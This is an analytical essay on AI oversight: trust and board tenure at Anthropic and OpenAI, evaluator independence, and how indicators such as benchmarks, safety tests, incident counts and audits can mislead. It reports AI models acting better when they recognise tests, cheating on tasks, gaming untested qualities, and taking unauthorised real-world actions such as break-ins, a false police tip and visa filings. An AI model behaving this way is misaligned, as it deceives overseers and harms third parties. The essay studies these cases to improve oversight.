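Critics of the trust have worried less about how long trustees serve than about whether others can take away the trustees' power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post, pointed out that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. It also questioned a clause that lets the company and some long-standing stockholders enforce the trust agreement. A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, expressed less concern about this clause, because someone independent had explained that it was normal in Delaware law and mattered only if the trust broke its rules.

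loops found nothing in the company's charter that would let other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the unpublished trust agreement. It is therefore hard for outsiders to judge how secure the trustees are. *What could be more topical on the EAF* makes a broader complaint that the company's governance is weak, opaque and open to influence from investors.

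Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public will give a company owned by its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. thezvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

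The trustees' main power is choosing directors, since they can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. In early October 2026, the trust could elect four of the seven directors but had filled only three of those seats. The fourth had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps resigned after two years. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president; and a representative of investors. If the two groups of three disagreed, Dario Amodei could break the tie. The vacancy left the trust without a majority, although its formal powers had not changed.

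The trust may also have less control over one seat after the share sale. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust will elect three directors and nominate a seventh, but a committee that the founders will probably control must approve the nominee. If the founders use this veto, the trust could lack a reliable board majority even with five long-serving trustees.

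### Directors' terms at Anthropic

The two members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. If either left, the committee would lose half of its accumulated knowledge.

Anthropic plans to introduce longer board terms once most of the founders have gone and their special share no longer exists, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026). The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Research on staggered boards at other companies has reached mixed conclusions about their effect on company value and barely covers safety.

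The change may also come too late to matter much. thezvi expects the founders' special share to last well past the time when Anthropic thinks AI will transform the world. If he is right, the directors who oversee the most dangerous years will serve under the earlier rules.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the company that develops and sells OpenAI's models. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly every director of the foundation also sits on the company's board, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, chose the current board. This overlap may keep the foundation well informed, but it also means that its directors largely oversee themselves. Under the October 2025 restructuring, the foundation's safety and security committee kept the power to hold back a model's release.

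Fried, a critic whom Fortune interviewed, doesn't expect the current directors to do anything extreme soon. He argues that people should judge a governance arrangement over decades and "imagine successors who are not as congenial". His point applies to both good and bad overseers with short tenures, because their successors inherit the same powers and may use them differently.

Overseers can lose their positions by using their formal power, as happened at OpenAI. In November 2023, four directors of its nonprofit board voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within two weeks he had returned and three of the four had left the board. Their departures had little to do with their formal terms, since most of the company's employees had threatened to leave. A director who remembers this might hesitate to confront a popular chief executive even if her term had five years left.

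Alphabet and Meta elect their whole boards every year, but some directors have served for more than 15 years. John Hennessy joined Google's board in 2004 and was still chairing Alphabet's in 2025. Marc Andreessen joined Meta's board in 2008 and was still on it in 2025. The founders control most of the votes at each company, so a one-year term is mostly a formality for such directors as long as they keep the founders' support. Neither company has an outside body like Anthropic's trust that elects a majority of its directors.

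### Evaluators whom developers can drop

OpenAI and Anthropic have also promoted using independent firms to evaluate their safety practices. According to the Associated Press, the companies can limit these firms' access and stop using them. An evaluator's tenure therefore depends on the company it evaluates, much as Gujarat's auditors once depended on the plants they measured.

A longer contract might help an evaluator start work that takes a year or two. It would do less to make the evaluator honest if the developer could still decide whether to renew the contract. A system like Gujarat's new one, with random assignment and central payment, would need enough qualified firms and a regulator that could require developers to admit them.

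### What short terms might achieve

One argument for short terms is that expertise in AI goes out of date quickly. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier tests covered only an agent's final answer, which can miss serious mistakes along the way. An overseer who learned her methods several years ago might trust such tests for too long. But a short term helps only if her replacement knows more, and an agency can also hire younger specialists without replacing its head. Anthropic's trustees have mostly come from other fields, so the trust seems to depend on general judgement, which probably goes out of date more slowly than knowledge of particular models.

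Frequent renewal also gives appointers a chance to replace a poor overseer, but they need enough time to judge her work first. The American centre's first director of 2026 lost his job after a few days, too soon for anyone to have learned much about how he did it. The trust's yearly review is easier to defend because the reviewers work alongside the person they are judging, but colleagues can be reluctant to remove each other.

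The third argument, that frequent turnover makes capture harder, is weaker if overseers can go to work for the developer when they leave. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left Anthropic's trust in August 2026, after less than a year, to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee, but his move shows that a short term does not protect against this route to capture. A waiting period before trustees can take company jobs would address it more directly, but would deter some good candidates.

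### What turnover might cost

Some useful oversight takes longer than a year or two to show results. A government testing centre might need several years to recruit specialists, build secure facilities and learn which of its tests predict real problems. A director who expects to leave before then gets more credit for announcing an agreement with a developer than for this slower work, even if the slower work matters more.

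When overseers leave, they also take knowledge that isn't written down, such as which of a developer's past assurances turned out to be wrong. When Anthropic announced Stubbs's appointment, two of the trust's four members had served for less than four months. Five days later the company filed its plans for one of the largest share sales in history. Shah and Fontaine could tell their new colleagues about earlier decisions, which is an advantage of replacing trustees a few at a time. The American centre had less continuity, because two permanent directors had left by July and the acting director also ran another institute.

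Staff can preserve knowledge when a head leaves, so the head's tenure is only a rough measure of how well an institution retains what it has learned. A centre with experienced scientists and a new director every year may do better than one with inexperienced scientists and a long-serving director. But that experience is of little use if no director stays long enough to act on it or if the scientists' reports remain unpublished.

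### If severe harm arrives within one term

The gap between how long overseers serve and how long safety results take to appear may be smaller for AI than for a gas plant. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as describing a plan to use AI to speed up development of better AI. If such plans succeed, the most serious risks could appear within a few years, when an overseer appointed today might still be in office.

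In the delay model, if slow work takes an average of two years to show results instead of eight, an overseer needs only about ten months in office, instead of 3.2 years, for it to earn more credit than visible work. A trustee with a one-year term would then spend 19% of her time on slow work. That would only match the share for an ordinary safety regulator with a four-year term and an eight-year delay.

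A higher risk of disaster also gives an overseer more reason to care about prevention. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year, and that an overseer can cut this to 5% on her first day. Over four years, she lowers the chance of a disaster from 34% to 19%. At the gas plant, the reduction was only about 4 percentage points.

Some long-term work would also deserve less priority in that case. If the greatest danger is two years away, a training programme that produces good inspectors in ten years won't help with it. An overseer who favours measures that work this year may be responding sensibly to the danger, however long her term. But she would look much the same as an overseer who favours them because she wants reappointment.

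The benefits of prevention are hard to see even when they arrive quickly. Suppose people think the yearly risk of a disaster is equally likely to be 5% or 10%. After four years without a disaster, their confidence in the lower figure should rise only from 50% to about 55%. If half of all overseers achieve the 5% risk and the rest the 10% risk, this difference explains about 3% of the variance in whether a disaster happens during a term. That is more than the 0.7% at the gas plant, but an overseer who halved the risk would still get very little credit for it.

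The overseer has more reason to fear blame because a disaster is now more likely to happen while she is in office. That fear gives her a reason to take precautions, but also a reason to resign early or to keep a record showing that she followed every procedure. In the most extreme scenarios, such as the human extinction that some AI developers warn about, nobody would be left to blame her or learn from the mistake.

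## Which indicators AI overseers can use and how each can mislead

Overseers of AI developers can choose from four main kinds of indicator. All of them can improve within a year or two, whether or not the models become safer.

| Indicator | What it counts | What it stands for | How soon it moves | Who can shift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability scores | Problems a model solves | How powerful, and so how dangerous, the model could be | With each new model | Developers, by training on similar problems, and testers, by choosing how to score |
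| Safety test results | Harmful or disobedient acts during tests | How the model behaves in real use | Within weeks | Developers, and the model itself if it recognises the test |
| Incident counts | Known cases of harm or unauthorised action | How often models do damage | In days, or only after many months | Whoever decides how hard to look and what qualifies |
| Compliance measures | Frameworks published, audits completed, thresholds crossed | Whether developers manage risks well | Within months | Developers, auditors and legislators |

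### Capability scores

Overseers can use capability scores to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, so a score that is too low can be as harmful as one that is too high. SWE-bench Verified asks models to write code that solves 500 real software problems, and checks the code with automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

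Faulty tests make a model look weaker than it is, and problems it has seen before make it look stronger, so an overseer who knew about both faults still couldn't tell whether a score of 80% was too high or too low. Newer benchmarks still need to be checked. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, in 2026.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. One reason to count these attempts as failures is that the model didn't do the task. But cheating can take skill, and that skill may be part of what makes the model dangerous.

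If a regulator required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed them would depend on a scoring rule that few ministers or directors would hear about. METR had also warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is a second reason to doubt the two higher figures.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know in advance when optimising a proxy will start to harm the goal. They are writing about how developers train models, and their conclusion that training needs a firm limit depends on further assumptions about how powerful systems behave. But their claim about proxies also seems right for benchmarks. An overseer can't know beforehand that a benchmark will be informative up to a score of 90%, so she has to keep checking the benchmark itself.

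### Safety tests and models that recognise them

In a safety test, evaluators put a model in a situation where it could do harm and record what it does. The result is a poor guide to the model's behaviour in real use if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Published measurements suggest that leading models can often tell a test from ordinary use, though not reliably.

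Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 2% of real tasks but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, testers will measure a rate of 1%. If the next version recognises 90% of them, they will measure 0.2%. The overseer would see a fivefold improvement, although the new version still breaks its instructions in 2% of real tasks.

Models can also mistake reality for a test. When Anthropic investigated cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, it found that the models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet. A model that behaves well whenever it believes the stakes are real could still do damage by making this mistake.

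More realistic tests should be harder for models to recognise as tests, but they can cause incidents themselves. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

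### How long incidents take to surface

Incident counts seem closer to the goal because they record what models did outside a test. But people can count only the incidents they have found, and several from 2026 took months to surface.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | 11–13 July | By 20 July | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July |
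| An AI agent gained access to a Medicare portal | June | August | The government, in September |
| Claude models broke into three organisations' systems | From April | July | The public, on 30 July |
| A Claude model sent police a false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | The police, on 7 October |
| A Claude model filed 20 US visa applications | August 2025 and May 2026 | Late September 2026 | The State Department, on 8 October |

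The Hugging Face attack surfaced quickly because the victim noticed it. The other incidents were less noticeable. In the police case, PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that a spam filter stopped the tip before detectives saw it, so nobody outside Anthropic had a reason to complain.

The visa dates are less certain. PJ Media relies on a State Department official who said 19 of the applications dated from August 2025. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says only that the model filed them "across May and August", which could mean 2026. If the official is right, the earliest applications went unnoticed for about 13 months.

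With delays like these, an overseer who serves for three months, as Chris Fall did at the American testing centre, may leave before anyone finds the incidents from his tenure, and his successor would then have to explain them.

### Why a low count can mean weak detection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company found its three breaches by reviewing transcripts of past tests. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). If each breach appeared in only one transcript, a random check of 1,000 would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of them. Anthropic would have had to check about 89,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

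The company then widened its search to tests in which it had deliberately allowed internet access, and later to less serious cases. It found the visa applications, the police tip and other actions that Ghaffary describes in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Anthropic's public count of incidents rose between July and October partly because the company had looked harder, and a developer that had never reviewed its transcripts could have reported none.

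The count also depends on which incidents qualify. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, reports that California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. An overseer who tracked only California's mandatory reports would have missed one of the most serious AI incidents of the year.

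GovAI recommends that governments also require reports of near misses, and of incidents that happen during training, testing and internal use. Like small leaks at a refinery, near misses are common enough to reveal a trend, but developers can more easily leave them out of reports because there may be no victim. GovAI therefore suggests trying out legal protection for developers who report early and candidly. But too much protection could shelter a developer whose carelessness caused the incident.

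In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force also told developers to disclose incidents immediately. It said the process "is not optional", but according to PJ Media it didn't specify any penalty for failing to disclose. Hoefer reports that the force then asked a defence official, Emil Michael, to design the reporting process. The next day, federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

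### Frameworks, audits and thresholds

Compliance measures are the easiest to collect, because the law requires developers to produce documents and the overseer can check whether they exist. SB 53, California's main law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could help kill 50 or more people, cause losses of over $1 billion through theft or damage, or let someone release a chemical or biological weapon, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines* (2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

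According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the state trusts developers to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence because they know most about their models, while public bodies check their claims. This should also produce evidence for better laws later. The weakness is that checking takes more work than publishing. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opposition.

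A developer can also comply without making anything safer. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, points out that the law doesn't require a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk it has identified in a model already in use. An overseer who counted published frameworks and risk assessments could report full compliance while the risk remained.

Other governments have adopted related rules:

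- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.
- Illinois has adopted a framework inspired by California's, according to Ziosi.
- The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Its code of practice sets different deadlines according to severity. GovAI notes that OpenAI told the EU about the Hugging Face attack, but that EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

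Britain has no comparable law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims. Developers told the committee they wouldn't release unsafe models, but each developer sets its own threshold for "unsafe" and judges whether its models meet it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

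Many of these rules apply only above a threshold. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its stricter duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. These thresholds are quick to check and hard to argue about. But computing power is a proxy for capability, and developers keep finding ways to do more with less of it. If the amount needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in three years by one trained with about 1.25 × 10²⁵, far below California's threshold. A revenue threshold can similarly miss a small company with a dangerous model.

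A count of completed audits does not show how demanding they were. A California Assembly analysis of a bill on AI auditors distinguishes a minimum standard, under which auditors check whether a system meets legal requirements, from an advanced standard, under which they check whether it substantially exceeds them. Two audits at the minimum standard would look better in a yearly total than one at the advanced standard.

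### When a model moves its effort to what tests cover

Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that when existing tests miss something important, adding more will not eliminate the problem as long as any important quality remains untested. They adapt Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model, with an AI system in place of the contractor.

The system divides a limited amount of effort among many qualities of its work, such as accuracy and caution. Its developer can test only some of them. The weight that the system gives to each quality is

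tested quality: λ × r + (1 − λ) × w

untested quality: (1 − λ) × w

where w is how much the developer really values the quality, r is the reward that the tests give for it, and λ is how far the system follows the tests rather than the developer's real goal. If λ were zero, the system would divide its effort exactly as the developer wanted.

Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, tests cover only one of them, and r and w are both 1. If λ is 0.5, the tested quality gets a weight of 1 and the untested one 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the system puts 80% of its effort into the tested quality. The total value of the work is then 5% lower than with an even split, which would be best. If λ is 0.9, the tested quality gets 99% of the effort and the total value is 23% lower than with an even split.

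The main result, that untested qualities get too little effort, follows from the assumptions, but some further claims don't hold up as well. Wang and Huang define an index as the system's weight on a quality divided by its true value, and state that a tested quality gets too little effort when its index is below 1. In the example with λ at 0.5, cutting the reward r to 0.9 lowers the tested quality's index to 0.95, but that quality still gets 78% of the effort, which is far too much. Whether a quality gets too little effort depends on how its index compares with the others, so an overseer shouldn't read an index below 1 as a sign of neglect.

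Wang and Huang also consider systems that use many tools, such as a web browser and an email account. The tools can interact, so the number of qualities to test grows much faster than the number of tools. Suppose every pair of tools interacts and the developer can run two tests per tool. With 10 tools there are 55 qualities, and 20 tests cover 36% of them. With 100 tools there are 5,050, and 200 tests cover only 4%.

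Their model doesn't support their conclusion that gaming gets worse without limit as coverage falls. In the model, a system that nobody tests follows only its own version of the developer's goal and divides its effort correctly. Under the assumptions of the first example, the share of value lost falls from 5.7% with 10 tools to 1.7% with 100, because a few tested qualities can't draw much effort away from thousands of others. The loss could still grow if the rewards for the tested qualities also grew. Low coverage is still dangerous, because an overseer can't see most of what the system does.

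Wang and Huang also make two conjectures. The first is that a system above some level of capability would start to put effort into making its work harder to evaluate. The second is that, around this level, a more capable system could leave its developer worse off. Both require the extra assumption that evaluation does not become more effective as systems become more capable. The paper contains no experiments, but it suggests giving the same model different numbers of tools and measuring the qualities that its tests leave out.

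### Audits with deep access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine a developer's internal records, training methods and staff as well as its finished models. It describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest, they can rule out serious deception. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible.

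This would help most with the gap between what a developer publishes and what it does. An auditor who can read internal test records could notice, for example, that nobody has searched them for break-ins. But a company can change its model a week after an audit, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. A count of completed audits would then be even less useful, because some of those audits would have expired.

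They also warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise, and that auditors who depend on developers for money may judge them leniently. Random assignment and central payment, as in Gujarat, may be harder to organise for AI auditors, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them move between developers, governments and research groups. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI, and one at the California office that receives developers' incident reports. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry, but this would further shrink the pool of auditors.

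### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. For an AI model, the argument might be that the model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, or that its safeguards would stop it from helping if it could.

A safety case has an advantage over a test score because the developer has to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion. An overseer can then see which claims matter most and what would refute them. A good safety case would, for instance, have to address the possibility that the model detected that it was being tested.

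The developer usually writes the safety case, though, and wants it to succeed. Long arguments can also seem stronger than they are. If a case depends on ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. A non-specialist director may find the case convincing and not notice this. If a regulator judges its staff by the number of safety cases they approve, the staff will also have a reason to approve weak ones.

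### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months, so they can see how it makes decisions and follow up on things that look odd. They should depend less on what the developer chooses to report. They could also find incidents sooner, because they wouldn't have to wait for the developer to look.

The main objection concerns their independence. METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed, but both sides must agree to any extension, so Anthropic could refuse one. METR's earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR did that work with a model from the same family as the one that took part in the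 attack.

Evaluators also feel some of this pressure. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous, a METR employee, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that the developers will keep working with them. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a stronger claim by Dan Hendrycks, a critic of Anthropic, that numerous safety groups had privately agreed with a public statement against the company but were afraid to lose funding or relationships by signing it. He didn't name the groups, so his claim is hard to check.

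None of this shows that METR softened a finding. An evaluator with $400,000 of free credits may learn more than one without them. But an overseer who uses the number of evaluators inside a company to measure scrutiny should also know who can end their access and whether they can publish what they find.

### California's November proposals

In November 2026, a report for California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed replacing much of the trust SB 53 places in developers with requirements. The state would set minimum safety standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The report also suggests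 that the state consider assigning auditors to developers, which would remove some of the pressure that Saurous described.

The proposal to cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours would probably help less than it seems. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and another nine to tell the police. A 48-hour deadline starting at discovery would have cut the total from 81 days to 74. Requiring monthly searches of test records would have saved far more time. A short deadline could even discourage searching, since a developer has nothing to report until it finds something.

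Under the report's proposals, the state could also order the immediate shutdown of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Developers could challenge the order in court, but would have to obey it unless a court suspended it. Steve Hilton, the Republican candidate for governor, called the idea of a kill switch "a gimmick". A more specific objection is that a shutdown helps only if somebody detects the danger in time, and it can't recall a model people have already copied widely.

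A further power would let California limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI, but the state would hold it in reserve until such work created a material risk of catastrophe. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, argues that the limit should start now because the danger may become clear only when it is too late to act. A reserve power needs some indicator to trigger it, and the campaigners would be right to worry about delay if that indicator came as late as the incident reports did in 2026. An immediate limit avoids the delay but could restrict useful research before anyone knows how dangerous it is.

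The recommendations still need legislation. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom asked lawmakers to pass the necessary bills within 30 days, before he leaves office. Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill with similar requirements. The end of his term may explain the hurry, but the summer's incidents explain his change of mind at least as well. He could claim credit for a law as soon as he signed it, while its effect on safety would appear under his successor, Xavier Becerra, or later. Hashim and colleagues report that Becerra has promised to work on the recommendations from January.

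### Two dashboards for a director with two years left

Suppose a director joins an AI developer's safety committee and expects to serve two years. Each month she sees a dashboard, a one-page summary of safety figures. The quick version lists the number of incidents found in the past year, the share of safety tests passed and the number of audits completed.

In a fuller version, outside testers plant 50 harmless fake incidents in the company's records each year and count how many its monitoring catches. The director also keeps a list of serious findings that the company hasn't resolved, to hand to her successor.

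The table compares two ways that her term could go. All the numbers are invented.

| | At the start | After two years, if monitoring improves | After two years, if monitoring declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real incidents in the year (nobody sees this) | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| **Quick dashboard** | | | |
| Incidents found | 8 | 18 | 4 |
| Safety tests passed | 94% | 95% | 99% |
| Audits completed | 2 | 2 | 4 |
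| **Added on the fuller dashboard** | | | |
| Planted incidents caught, out of 50 | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Estimated real incidents | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Serious findings unresolved at handover | 5 | 7 | 2 |

On the quick dashboard, the director who improves monitoring seems to have failed, because incidents have more than doubled and her other figures have barely moved. The director who lets monitoring decline seems to have halved incidents and doubled the number of audits. If the board uses these figures to decide whom to reappoint, it will keep the wrong director.

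The fuller dashboard corrects this by dividing the number of real incidents found by the share of planted incidents that monitoring caught. At the start, monitoring caught 10 of 50 planted incidents, or 20%, and 8 real incidents were found, so the estimated total was about 40. Two years later, monitoring caught 60% of planted incidents and 18 real ones were found, so the estimated total was about 30.

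With only 50 planted incidents, the true detection rate at the start could plausibly be between 11% and 33%, which would put the real number of incidents between about 24 and 71. The later estimate ranges from about 25 to 39, so the director can't be confident that incidents fell. But a rise from 10 to 30 detections out of 50 is very unlikely to be chance, so well within her two years she has strong evidence that detection improved.

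The unresolved findings need more careful reading because a company that looks harder finds more problems. The better director hands over seven and the worse one two. If the board rewarded a short list, a director could close findings early or avoid opening them. The list is more useful if each entry gives the date of the finding, the person responsible and the evidence needed to close it. A year later, the director's successor could report which findings were real and which closed ones had to be reopened.

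That later report would also give the director some credit after she leaves. In the delay model described earlier, a director with two years left does no slow work if she gets no such credit. If she expects 20% of the credit, she spends roughly the first quarter of her term on slow work.

Managers could game the fuller dashboard too. They might learn which incidents are planted, or tune their monitoring to catch the kinds that testers usually plant. The estimate of real incidents is reliable only if planted ones are as easy to find as real ones, and a new kind of misbehaviour may be much harder to find. Outside testers should therefore choose the planted incidents, change them often and model some of them on incidents that the company missed, perhaps starting with the false police tip.
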